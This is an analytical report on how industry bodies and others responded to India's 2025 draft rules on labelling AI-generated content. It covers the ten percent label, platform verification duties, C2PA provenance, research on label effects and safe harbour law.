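# How Indian and global tech industry bodies responded to India's rules on labelling synthetic content

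## What the October 2025 draft required and who answered it

On 22 October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules on labelling content that people make or alter with computers, above all with artificial intelligence. The draft would have required online services that offer tools for producing such content to label the output. The label had to cover at least a tenth of an image or play during the first tenth of an audio clip. The largest social networks would have had to ask every uploader whether a post was synthetic and check the answer. Trade bodies for the software, internet and video industries filed objections over the next three weeks. MeitY issued final rules in February 2026 and proposed a stricter label that April.

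The draft would have changed a set of rules from 2021, the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, or IT Rules. The government had issued these rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and had already amended them in 2022 and 2023. One part of the rules covers online news publishers and streaming services, but the labelling amendments placed duties only on intermediaries. Most of the later argument is therefore about what an intermediary is and what it could lose.

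### Intermediaries and safe harbour

An intermediary receives, stores or transmits content on behalf of someone else, or provides a service connected with that content. *India's proposed new draft rules regulating Synthetic Media* (2025), by the law firm AZB & Partners, lists web hosts, online marketplaces, search engines and telecom companies as examples.

Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, a protection known as safe harbour. To keep it, an intermediary must, among other conditions, exercise the due diligence set out in the IT Rules. If a user uploads a fabricated video of a well-known banker recommending a fraudulent investment and a victim sues the platform, the platform can rely on section 79 only if it followed the rules. Otherwise it has to defend the case without that protection. It may still win, but it now faces a legal risk for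 every similar post. The draft set no fine of its own, so it relied on the threat of losing safe harbour to make platforms comply.

Social networks with more than five million registered users in India, which the rules call significant social media intermediaries (SSMIs), have extra duties. AZB & Partners says Meta, YouTube and X are likely to qualify. The government set the threshold in a February 2021 notification, according to Nishith Desai Associates (2025), another law firm.

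### What the ministry wanted

MeitY said it was worried about deepfakes, which are realistic audio or video of things that never happened. Rediff's *AI Content Labelling* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that viral clips had shown generative AI could produce "convincing falsehoods". The ministry listed the harms as misinformation, damaged reputations, manipulated elections and financial fraud.

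S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, later gave a simpler reason for labelling at an event organised by the trade body Nasscom. Krishnan said a label offers people "the opportunity to examine" a piece of content, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Krishnan added that the duties would fall on AI toolmakers and social platforms, and that these were large firms with the technical means to comply. This reason for labelling applies whether or not the content is harmful, which helps to explain why the ministry drafted the rules so broadly.

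### The definition

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) begins by defining a new legal term, "synthetically generated information" (SGI). Rule 2(1)(wa) covers any information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" by computer, as long as the result "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

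The draft never uses the words "artificial intelligence", and its definition does not require an intention to deceive or a likelihood of harm. A real holiday photograph that a phone has automatically brightened meets the first test, because software altered it, and arguably the second, because it looks authentic. An obvious cartoon probably fails the second. The definition does not exclude text either, and Nishith Desai Associates thought it could cover a message that autocorrect had corrected.

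Two supporting clauses fitted the new term into the existing rules. One of them, Rule 2(1A), provided that references in the IT Rules to "information" used to commit an unlawful act include SGI. A platform would therefore have to treat an unlawful deepfake like any other unlawful post, including by removing it on a court order or government notification.

Under the other clause, a proviso to rule 3(1)(b), platforms would not lose safe harbour for removing prohibited material through "reasonable efforts" or after a complaint. Safe harbour depends partly on a platform not selecting or modifying what it carries, so a platform that removes posts on its own initiative might fear losing it.

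### The label and the tenth

Rule 3(3) applied to any intermediary whose service "may enable, permit, or facilitate" making or altering SGI. The intermediary had to ensure that each item was "prominently labelled or embedded with a permanent unique metadata or identifier". Metadata is information attached to a file, such as a record of the program that made it, and viewers usually don't see it.

The draft requires the label, metadata or identifier to be "visibly displayed or made audible in a prominent manner", which leaves little room to use a hidden record instead of a visible label. The marking must cover at least ten percent of the visual display's surface area or, for audio, the first ten percent of the running time.

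A vertical phone video usually measures 1080 by 1920 pixels, or 2,073,600 in all. A label covering a tenth of that area would take up 207,360 pixels, equal to a band 192 pixels high across the full width. A square label in the corner would be about 455 pixels on each side, or about 42 percent of the video's width. On a picture of any size, a label with the same proportions as the picture would have sides about 32 percent as long as the picture's, because the square root of 0.1 is about 0.316.

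For audio, the draft required a notice lasting the first ten percent of the clip, or six seconds of a 60-second clip. Nishith Desai Associates gave the example of a ten-minute recording, where the notice would fill the first minute. In a two-hour recording it would last twelve minutes, and in a five-second voice note it would last half a second, hardly enough to speak a warning. Nishith Desai Associates also found no reason given for the ten percent figure and no technical standard for the identifiers.

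The draft set a minimum size for a visual label but no minimum time on screen, so a video-maker could not tell whether the label had to stay up for the whole video. The April 2026 proposal addresses this point. The October draft also did not specify whether a video with a soundtrack needed the audible notice as well as the visible one.

Under the last part of Rule 3(3), the intermediary "shall not enable the modification, suppression or removal" of the label or identifier. "Enable" is a broad word that could cover a service that never removes labels itself but offers a cropping tool that lets users cut them off.

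It is not entirely clear who had to apply the label. The label had to show that the item came from the intermediary's own tool, so Nishith Desai Associates concluded that a platform need not label material made elsewhere and uploaded to it. AZB & Partners noted that a chatbot that produces a picture in answer to a prompt generates the content itself, so it may not be holding anything "on behalf of" a third party and may not be an intermediary at all. If so, rule 3(3) would not cover some of the services that Krishnan described as its target. The government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that an AI service's status depends on what it does, as reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

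### Declaration and verification

Rule 4(1A) dealt with material from any source, but only on the SSMIs. Before a post appeared, the platform had to do three things in order:

1. require the user to declare whether the post was synthetic;
2. use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated detection, to verify the declaration;
3. display a clear label or notice if either the user or the check identified the post as synthetic.

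This rule called only for "an appropriate label or notice", with no ten percent minimum. Press accounts sometimes conflated the two duties. Nagar (2025), in *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules*, wrote that Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and X would have to ensure the ten percent minimum was met. Under the draft's wording, that is true of content users make with those platforms' own AI tools. For a video made elsewhere, the platform would have to ask the user whether it was synthetic, check the answer, and label the video if it was, but the label could be any size.

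The two rules were meant to catch different content. A video generated with software on a home computer involves no intermediary's tool, so it need not carry a label when it reaches the platform. Only the user's declaration and the platform's check could then identify it as synthetic. The draft set no penalty for users who lied, as Nishith Desai Associates pointed out, so platforms would have to rely mainly on their own detection.

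For companies with millions of uploads to process, the draft's most consequential ambiguity was probably whether they had to guarantee that synthetic content was labelled or only make a reasonable effort. The operative clause required reasonable measures, a standard that a platform can meet even when its detector misses something. But an explanation at the end of the rule extended the platform's responsibility to ensuring that "no synthetically generated information is published without such declaration or label", which reads like a guarantee. Under a further proviso, a platform would be treated as having failed in due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that broke the rules.

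### Three weeks to answer

MeitY first asked for comments by 6 November, fifteen days after publication. On 6 November, Nagar reported an extension to 13 November. Several industry players had requested more time, according to Sharma's Hindustan Times report, *Draft deepfake rules not practical* (2025). The draft left the commencement date blank, so respondents did not know how much time they would get to build what the final rules required.

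The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a global association of companies that mostly sell software to other businesses, filed on 4 November, before the extension. Its submission, BSA (2025), lists 45 members, including Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Zoom, but not Google or Meta. BSA wanted the rules to focus on consumer-facing services and made no specific request about user declarations or their verification.

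BSA had already asked for separate treatment of business software in a February 2024 letter to the ministry about deepfakes, some twenty months before the draft proposed a ten percent label. Grover's (2024) Financial Express article, *BSA Encourages Use of Watermarks, Other Disclosure Methods for AI-Generated Content*, quotes from the letter. In the letter, BSA's India manager, Venkatesh Krishnamoorthy, argued that intermediaries differ in role and function and do not all have the same ability to deal with the problem. The 2025 submission, which Krishnamoorthy also signed, repeats the letter's phrase about "service-level, technical, functional, and user-based distinctions".

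The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) represents the companies with most at stake under rule 4(1A). Sharma lists Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Snapchat, Reddit, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and the telecom operators Jio and Airtel among its members. IAMAI filed an eleven-page submission late on 13 November, which Sharma read. Aryan seems to have read it too, as *AI content norms unimplementable* (Aryan, 2025), published in Business Standard, quotes several passages. Both reporters give the submission's verdict on the draft as "unimplementable", which is good evidence that IAMAI used the word.

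IAMAI's own public account is much milder. The November issue of its newsletter, *Samachar* (2025), gives the submission one short paragraph, which reports that IAMAI found the definition overly broad and existing law sufficient but does not mention verification. Sharma quotes an unnamed person close to IAMAI as saying that rule 4(1A) was the large platforms' biggest concern, and that statement deserves less weight than the document itself. The December issue of *Samachar* (2025) reports that industry representatives raised the definition again on 19 December at a meeting with the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting.

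The Asia Video Industry Association (AVIA) responded on behalf of companies that make and distribute programmes. Its members are local, regional and multinational companies that create and buy video, according to its earlier filing to India's telecom regulator (AVIA, 2024). Its two-page letter of 13 November, *Proposed Amendments to the Information Technology* (2025), sought an exemption for broadcasters' and publishers' content. AVIA also wrote that it had had only limited time to consult its members and requested a further round of consultation, so the letter is best read as a first reaction.

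The position of Nasscom, the main trade body for India's technology industry, is the hardest of the five to establish. Its views became public through an Economic Times report, which Werner (2025) summarised on 13 November in *India's Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content*. According to that summary, Nasscom wanted rules aimed at harmful or misleading media and worried about the cost to startups and small businesses. A summary of a news report is enough to show the direction of Nasscom's argument, but not its wording. The complaints about the ten percent mark in the same report came from unnamed executives, not from Nasscom.

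The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data-protection body that Nasscom set up, published a fuller text, an undated two-page summary of its submission, arranged clause by clause. In it, DSCI proposed stronger duties for riskier content. In an earlier joint filing to the telecom regulator, NASSCOM and DSCI (2022) warned that a broad definition of AI could cover ordinary software. Industry made much the same complaint about synthetically generated information (SGI) three years later. Still, DSCI's summary shows only DSCI's position, not necessarily Nasscom's.

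Some of these five bodies share members, so when several of them make the same point, some of the same companies may be making it more than once. Amazon belongs to IAMAI, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, belongs to BSA. Google also belongs to IAMAI, and Nasscom's *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2025) names both Google and Amazon Web Services among the member organisations at a meeting on data centres.

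The ministry's handling of submissions makes it harder to compile a complete record of responses. Outlook Money's *Tighter Norms* (2026) reported that MeitY promised to hold comments on its April 2026 proposal "in fiduciary capacity" and disclose them to nobody. Nishith Desai Associates' account of the October 2025 consultation gives the email address, file format and deadline for comments, but mentions no such promise. BSA, AVIA and DSCI made their views public themselves.

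## The November 2025 objections to the definition, the label and the metadata

### Everyday edits

All five trade bodies thought the definition too broad, and most pointed to everyday editing. IAMAI's examples, which Aryan quotes from the unpublished submission, were a colour-corrected photograph and an audio track with the background noise removed. Both fall within the draft's definition, but IAMAI argued that such edits do not mislead anyone "in any material sense". BSA listed cropping, resizing, video compression and text summaries.

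IAMAI also gave the example of satire, parody and stylised content, which can look inauthentic on purpose with no risk of deceiving people. This doesn't show that the draft overreaches, because content that looks inauthentic falls outside its definition and would need no label. Realistic satire is a harder case. An AI-generated video of a minister singing a film song would need a label under the draft, and although most viewers would get the joke, some would not.

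At a December 2025 roundtable organised by The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank, the video creator Tuheena Raj distinguished "AI-authored" from "AI-enhanced" content. Raj feared losing viewers' trust if every video carried an AI banner "just because I used captions or a clean-up tool", according to *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules* (Lokmat Times, 2025), an agency report that draws on the organisers' press release.

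Groups outside industry objected too. WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, told the ministry that the framework was too broad and could lead platforms to take down satire and journalism. The think tank IGAP criticised the lack of a "materiality threshold", or minimum degree of alteration that matters, according to Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY's draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*.

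IAMAI concluded that India needed no special rules for synthetic content. It said the IT Act, the existing IT Rules and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, already covered the harms, and that the ministry should treat unlawful content the same way whatever technology produced it. The argument is fair for fraud and defamation, but those laws apply to unlawful content, and the ministry also wanted people to know when lawful content was synthetic.

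### Intent, harm and risk

The other bodies proposed narrower definitions. BSA wanted the rules to cover only content "intended or likely to mislead or cause harm", and to exclude benign or incidental changes and material made inside businesses. AVIA suggested covering content that "deceptively" appears authentic and is meant or likely both to harm users and to break the law. It also wanted to delete the words "modified" and "altered" so that ordinary editing would be exempt.

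AVIA's wording would exempt too much. It would require a label only when content is both harmful and illegal, so a misleading but lawful video would need no label, and an unlawful one would usually have to be removed anyway. Deleting "modified" and "altered" would also let companies argue that a face swap is exempt, because it changes part of a real recording.

Any test of intent or harm is also difficult to use because someone has to apply it before the label goes on. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a realistic picture of anxious customers queuing outside a bank. The picture could illustrate a novel or a staff training course, or support a rumour meant to start a bank run. The image is the same in each case, and rule 3(3) would require the tool to mark it at creation, before anyone had posted it. If the duty depended on intent, the company would have to guess or ask the user,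 and a fraudster would lie. If it depended on likely harm, the company would have to predict where the picture would end up.

A social network has more information because it has the caption and the account, but it would still have to make this judgement for a very large number of posts before they appeared.

Excluding particular kinds of edit is much easier to administer than an intent-or-harm test, because software can distinguish cropping a photograph from inserting a person into it, whatever the user plans to do with the result. BSA asked for both, and the exclusions alone would cover IAMAI's examples of the photograph and the audio track.

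The European Union has since taken a similar approach. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as generated or manipulated content, and as a deepfake, under the EU's AI Act. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) explains that the guidelines exclude standard edits such as cropping, colour adjustment and compression, but cover changes to meaning or substance, such as altering a face or inserting an object. Content can be a deepfake even if its creator did not intend to deceive.

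This did not remove the need for judgement. Rijsbosch and colleagues turned the guidelines into written coding rules and applied them to 500 social media posts. Two people independently coded 450 of the posts and agreed 79 to 98 percent of the time on the main questions. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was between 0.59 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers still found the line "highly subjective", especially for videos that mix real and generated segments. They could take their time over each post and discuss disagreements, which a platform handling millions of uploads cannot do.

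DSCI proposed varying the duties by risk. Its high-risk group included realistic impersonations, election manipulation, simulated financial fraud, biometric deepfakes, intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. This content would carry:

- visible and persistent disclosures;
- embedded provenance records that follow a recognised standard such as C2PA;
- priority flagging;
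- detection whose accuracy outsiders could audit.

Medium-risk and mild-risk content, such as synthetic product endorsements or satire that viewers might take as fact, would carry contextual labels and notices explaining why it was labelled. Beyond labelling, platforms would act on this content after a complaint.

Tiers put the strongest warnings where a mistake would do the most harm. Raj wanted something similar, with strong labels mainly for finance, health, political messaging and deepfakes. But DSCI also objected that "reasonably appears to be authentic" was subjective, and its own tiers require at least as much judgement. For example, someone would have to decide whether viewers might mistake a piece of satire for news. The high-risk tier also includes child sexual abuse material, which is illegal, so a platform should remove it rather than label it.

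### The visible label

BSA argued that Rule 3(3) only appeared to offer a choice between a label and embedded metadata, because a company had to display whichever one it used. Nishith Desai Associates likewise summarised the ten percent minimum as applying to both labels and identifiers. BSA asked the ministry to delete the display requirement and accept machine-readable marks.

One of BSA's two reasons for disliking visible marks was that people can easily remove them with basic editing tools. A band along the edge of a picture can indeed be cropped off, though this also removes a tenth of the image. But metadata is even easier to remove, since taking a screenshot is enough. A visible label also reaches people who have no special software. If someone forwards a video through a messaging app that doesn't read provenance records, the recipient learns nothing from the metadata.

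The other reason was commercial. BSA wrote that visible marks spoil people's enjoyment and would make Indian works less competitive than works from countries without such a requirement. Its submission gives no figures, but the worry is plausible, since Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies reporting that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. The disadvantage shrinks, however, as other countries adopt similar rules. Since August 2026 the EU has required people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, although the duty has no ten percent minimum.

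AVIA objected that a single percentage does not account for the variety of screens, as viewers often switch from a phone to a television during the same programme. A label sized by percentage scales with the screen, so its physical height varies widely. A full-width label covering a tenth of the picture would be about 0.3 inches high on a six-inch phone held sideways and about 2.7 inches high on a 55-inch television. A label large enough to read on the phone would be far larger than necessary on the television.

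AVIA also warned that intrusive labels would push viewers towards pirated copies, which have no labels and may contain malware. It offered no evidence on how many would switch. AVIA assumed that intermediaries would have to label "all content", but the draft's ten percent minimum applied to material made or altered with an intermediary's own tools. A studio that edited a film on its own equipment would not have had to add the large label.

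### What labels do to belief

DSCI wrote that visible labels may not curb misinformation and can create "confusion or misplaced trust", citing studies it did not name. Recent experiments partly support this claim.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first of two experiments, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. The plain label barely changed whether people said they would share the post, while the labels that did not mention AI reduced intended sharing.

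The Indian draft required a label showing that content was synthetic, similar to the plain "AI-generated" label. The results therefore suggest that the draft's label would make people slightly more sceptical but do little to slow the spread of a false post. They give some support to DSCI's idea of stronger disclosures for dangerous content, although someone would first have to identify that content.

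Those experiments used only misleading AI-generated images, so they could not show how labels affect accurate posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. The study paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Labelled images had a small "AI-Generated" label in the corner.

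Participants rejected 84.9 percent of false claims with AI-generated images when the images were labelled and 82.1 percent when they were not. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true, which is the misplaced trust that DSCI described.

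These side effects also depend on how broad the definition is. If platforms label every brightened photograph, people will doubt a larger number of accurate posts. If the definition is narrow, or platforms miss much of the synthetic content, a larger number of false posts will benefit from having no label. The experiment therefore supports the industry's case for excluding routine edits, but not a definition so narrow that it leaves out realistic fabrications.

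*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, some participants watched a deepfake of a fictional official confessing to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 32 of 37 judged the official guilty because of the video. When warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 16 of 34 still did. In a control group that saw a version with the confession obscured, 5 of 48 did.

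The warning therefore reduced the video's influence considerably but left much of it in place. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. The groups were small, and because the official was fictional, some participants may have thought they were meant to judge a character within the story.

Experiments on labelling text have had mixed results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels did not significantly change how much policy messages persuaded 1,601 Americans. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that British adults in a survey rated text as less accurate when it carried an AI label, but that the wider effects were limited.

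None of these experiments varied the size of the label, so they give no reason to prefer a ten percent label to a small mark in the corner. They also measured whether people believed and shared the content, while S. Krishnan's stated aim was to give people a chance to examine what they see. A label can serve that aim even if many people still believe the content.

### How a C2PA credential works

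Where the draft asked for a "permanent unique metadata or identifier", BSA proposed an existing standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard defines a signed record called a Content Credential. In outline, and following the primer that BSA (2026) later sent to the ministry, it works like this:

1. A program that generates or edits a picture writes a record of how it did so, including the date, the tool and any edits.
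2. The program calculates a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data, and adds it to the record. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
3. The program signs the record with a private key, a secret code that belongs to the software or device. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
4. The program embeds the signed record in the file, and may also store a copy in an online database.
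5. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If both match, nobody has changed the picture or the record since signing.
6. The software can then display an icon or badge that opens the record.

A valid credential shows where a file came from, but the file's message can still be false. Most ordinary files have never had a credential, so a missing one proves very little.

The record is also easy to lose. When someone uploads a video, the platform usually re-encodes it, which means making a smaller copy in a standard format. The copy has no record unless the platform's software carries it across. Even then, re-encoding changes the data, so the old hash no longer matches and the platform has to sign a new record describing the change. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata.

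An invisible watermark can help recover the record. It consists of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can read. The changes can encode an identifier that survives some re-encoding and screenshots. The detector looks up the identifier in the database and retrieves the stored credential. This works only if the watermark survives, the database still holds the record and the viewer's software knows which detector to use.

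### Are the tools ready?

BSA described this combination as "secure, indelible provenance" and asked the ministry to accept C2PA as one way of complying. It argued that a separate Indian standard would raise costs for companies working in several countries. BSA has an interest in C2PA's adoption because its members Adobe and Microsoft helped found the coalition. In November 2025 it expected the International Organization for Standardization to approve C2PA that year, but its March 2026 primer still described approval as expected.

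IAMAI thought labelling "premature" because the tools were not yet "reliable, interoperable, or privacy-preserving", according to Aryan. DSCI called detection, watermarking and provenance tools "immature, non-interoperable, and easily bypassed", but still wanted high-risk content to carry C2PA records. People who make fraudulent deepfakes have the strongest reason to strip those records, so the measure would probably be least effective for the content that most concerned DSCI.

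In September 2026, ten months after the consultation, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. The platforms automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. All four labelled the files from Google's Gemini. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's files, but TikTok and YouTube did not, although the files carried C2PA records.

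The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original provenance signals were gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read, which include Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. This supports BSA's argument for using watermarks alongside metadata. It also supports the complaint about interoperability, because a mark that only its maker's tool can read is of limited use to others.

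The test was small and used a single account on each platform, but it suggests that IAMAI and DSCI were more accurate about everyday use than BSA was. Still, IAMAI's own members could fix part of the problem. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, could preserve credentials when they process uploads. TikTok already adds C2PA records of its own labels to files that users download.

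IAMAI's point about privacy also has some merit. A credential can include a creator's name and location, though marking a picture as AI-generated requires neither. Even without a name, a permanent unique identifier could let the authorities trace an anonymous satirist if a company kept a list linking each identifier to a user's account.

### Permanence and the ban on enabling removal

Representatives of two professional services firms supported the proposal, though neither firm runs a large social network that would have to build the system. Mondal reports in *Industry welcomes mandatory AI labels, presses for clear standards, non-removable IDs* that Mahesh Makhija of EY India welcomed both labels and "non-removable identifiers" on the day the ministry published the draft. Makhija called them a foundation for responsible AI adoption and said practical standards should come next. Akshay Garkel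 of Grant Thornton Bharat called the proposal timely.

The American Chamber of Commerce in India (AMCHAM India), whose members were more directly affected, later took a similar view. It represents more than 400 US companies. In *Trust, Traceability, and Transparency* (2026), written after the ministry issued its final rules, it endorsed mandatory labels and embedded metadata but warned that the necessary detection, verification and metadata-embedding capabilities were "still maturing".

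No current technique can make an identifier impossible to remove, so a law can only discourage people from removing it. The draft tried to do this by banning intermediaries from "enabling" the modification, suppression or removal of marks. BSA agreed that platforms should not remove credentials themselves, but asked the ministry to drop the ban on enabling others to do so. It argued that the ban would require a company supplying an AI model to police every product built on it and include terms protecting the labels in its contracts down the supply chain.

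This was one of BSA's stronger arguments. Read literally, "enable" would cover cropping tools and every phone that can take a screenshot, regardless of any particular connection to deepfakes. However, dropping the ban without a replacement would have left platforms free to discard metadata on upload, as most of those in the 2026 test did. BSA's later primer recommended a narrower rule that would prohibit companies from stripping provenance information unless they have a security reason.

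## The objections to platform verification, liability and cost

### Why rule 4(1A) worried the platforms most

Rule 4(1A) would have made the largest platforms collect and check users' declarations for everything posted, not only for content made with the platforms' own tools. A person close to IAMAI called the rule their biggest concern, probably because of this broad scope. According to Sharma, IAMAI argued in its submission that verifying every post was neither technically feasible nor legally sound.

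Mistakes were more serious because platforms could lose safe harbour. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, warned in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* that the clause on platforms that "failed to act upon" synthetic content could lead them to monitor too much and censor posts before publication.

The US Trade Representative's 2026 report on trade barriers mentions a related concern among US stakeholders about the IT Rules as a whole. They worry that the rules make individual employees criminally liable in some cases, according to Rediff's *US raises concerns over India's data protection, internet shutdown policies* (2026). The US-India Strategic Partnership Forum and the US-India Business Council do not appear to have published submissions on the draft.

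Later events suggest that the companies had reason to worry about safe harbour. *Meta Under Fire*, in Open Magazine, cited unnamed sources as saying that in August 2026 the government told Meta it might not count as an intermediary, because its algorithms determine who receives content. Outlook Business reported that a parliamentary committee threatened to have Meta's protection revoked and that police in Hyderabad had registered a case against the head of Meta India. The government's complaints were about child sexual abuse material and deepfakes rather than missing labels, and the committee's was about the deletion of one of the prime minister's videos.

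Because IAMAI considered existing law sufficient, it also objected that a separate clause for synthetic content could "expand or duplicate obligations" and lead to inconsistent enforcement, in a passage Aryan quotes. DSCI made a similar complaint about rule 2(1A), which added synthetic content to the rules on unlawful information, and asked the ministry to drop the clause or illustrate its scope. The objection is somewhat persuasive against rule 2(1A), because existing law already covered unlawful deepfakes, but much less so against rule 4(1A), which also covered lawful content.

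### How a detector's errors add up

Suppose people upload 10 million items to a platform, 5 percent of them synthetic, and the platform's detector correctly classifies 95 percent of both synthetic and genuine items. It flags 475,000 of the 500,000 synthetic items and misses 25,000. It also wrongly flags 475,000 of the 9.5 million genuine items. Half of all the flags are wrong because genuine items outnumber synthetic ones by nineteen to one.

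Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

| Synthetic share of 10 million uploads | Detector accuracy | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95,000 | 495,000 | 84% |
| 5% | 95% | 475,000 | 475,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 1,900,000 | 400,000 | 17% |
| 5% | 99% | 495,000 | 95,000 | 16% |

User declarations would reduce missed fakes but not false alarms. If users declared 300,000 of the 500,000 synthetic items in the original example, the detector would catch 190,000 of the remaining 200,000. It would still wrongly flag 475,000 genuine items, so 71 percent of its flags on undeclared items would be wrong.

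A platform that sets its detector to flag only the items that look most clearly synthetic will mislabel fewer genuine photographs but miss more fakes. The draft gave platforms a reason to flag more items, because they could lose safe harbour for missing a fake but faced no penalty for wrongly labelling a genuine post. A wrong label would harm users such as a journalist whose authentic footage of a riot was labelled as AI-generated.

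AMCHAM India wrote in February 2026 that no current detector was accurate enough for platforms to act on its results without a significant rate of false positives. It gave no measurements. At the 61 percent labelling rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured in September 2026, the platform in the example would label 305,000 synthetic items and miss 195,000. The rate could well be lower for files that lack the machine-readable signs most of the test files carried. The researchers uploaded only AI-made files, so their test did not measure how often platforms mislabel genuine ones.

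Rule 4(1A) is ambiguous, and how far these results support IAMAI depends on how it is read. The results are strong evidence against requiring platforms to guarantee that every synthetic post has a label, but much weaker evidence against requiring them to take reasonable technical measures. DSCI complained that the draft set no standard for such measures. AMCHAM India later asked for minimum detection standards and protection for platforms that comply in good faith, which would resolve the ambiguity while keeping verification.

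### Actual knowledge and Shreya Singhal

DSCI objected on legal grounds that checking posts before publication risks becoming "pre-screening", which it thought might conflict with the Supreme Court's interpretation of "actual knowledge" in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, where the phrase appears, a platform loses safe harbour if it does not quickly remove material after gaining actual knowledge, or being notified by the government, that someone is using the material to commit an unlawful act.

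The Court narrowed the clause by interpreting actual knowledge as knowledge of a court order requiring removal, in a passage reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. It reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook would otherwise have to judge which of "millions of requests" were legitimate. Government notifications still count, but only if they fall within the constitution's permitted grounds for restricting speech. A request from a private person is not enough to end the protection, according to WILMAP's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*, a Stanford summary of the case.

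AVIA wanted intermediaries to take content down only when they had "actual knowledge", a phrase it used without citing the case. It feared that they would otherwise protect themselves by removing legitimate news explainers, dramatisations and AI-assisted reconstructions. In objecting to rule 3(3), it also argued that intermediaries do not know what users upload and that making them label it before publication would be disproportionate, though this argument fits rule 4(1A) better.

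*Shreya Singhal* applies to rule 4(1A) only in part. The case concerned the removal of unlawful material, whereas the rule required labels on lawful material too. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law school blog, notes that the government relies on section 79(2)(c), which makes due diligence a separate condition for safe harbour. A platform could therefore lose safe harbour for neglecting due diligence even if no court had ordered it to remove anything.

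The Court's practical reasoning applies to rule 4(1A) better than its holding does. The Court thought that companies could not sensibly judge millions of requests, and the rule would have made them assess every upload. But DSCI exaggerated when it called this assessment a "quasi-judicial determination", because whether software generated a video is mainly a factual question, unlike the legal question of whether the video is defamatory.

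The Karnataka High Court had made the precedent less useful to platforms a month before the ministry published the draft. On 24 September 2025, it rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown demands. The court held that *Shreya Singhal*, which concerned rules from 2011, could not control the 2021 Rules. According to Storyboard18, the judge wrote that the precedent could not "by judicial alchemy be transposed" to the new dispute.

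SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* criticises this reasoning, arguing that only the intermediary rules had changed since 2015. The objection is strong because the Supreme Court defined actual knowledge by interpreting the Act, which ranks above the rules. X also maintained in its appeal that *Shreya Singhal* still applies in full, according to a press report carried by LexisNexis. The government's lawyer told the High Court that the government was considering asking for a review of *Shreya Singhal*, which suggests that it still saw the decision as an obstacle.

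Labelling raised another legal problem, because safe harbour depends partly on a platform not modifying the content it carries. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum argues that adding labels and metadata could count as modification, and that checking every post removes the neutrality that safe harbour requires. The draft protected platforms that removed content, but did not extend that protection to platforms that added labels. A court would probably not punish a platform for adding a label the rules required, but the ministry could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence to the draft.

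### Notice and action

DSCI asked the ministry to keep the existing system of notice and action and to consult the large platforms about feasible technical standards. Under notice and action, platforms don't check posts before they go up. They review a post if someone complains about it, and remove it if a court or the government orders them to. AVIA similarly asked the ministry to limit takedowns to cases where the platform has actual knowledge. It also wanted complaints about broadcasters' and publishers' content to go through the existing grievance system for those companies.

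This would greatly reduce the number of decisions. If users complained about one upload in a thousand, the platform in the earlier example would have to examine 10,000 posts instead of the 950,000 flagged by the detector. Mistakes would also affect fewer people, since the platform would not label or remove genuine posts that drew no complaints.

But people complain only after they have seen a post and become suspicious. A convincing fake of a well-known banker can persuade people to hand over their savings before anyone reports it. If platforms waited for a court order, as *Shreya Singhal* allows them to, the delay would be longer. And few people have a reason to report a harmless synthetic video, so notice and action would do little to help the ministry tell viewers what is synthetic.

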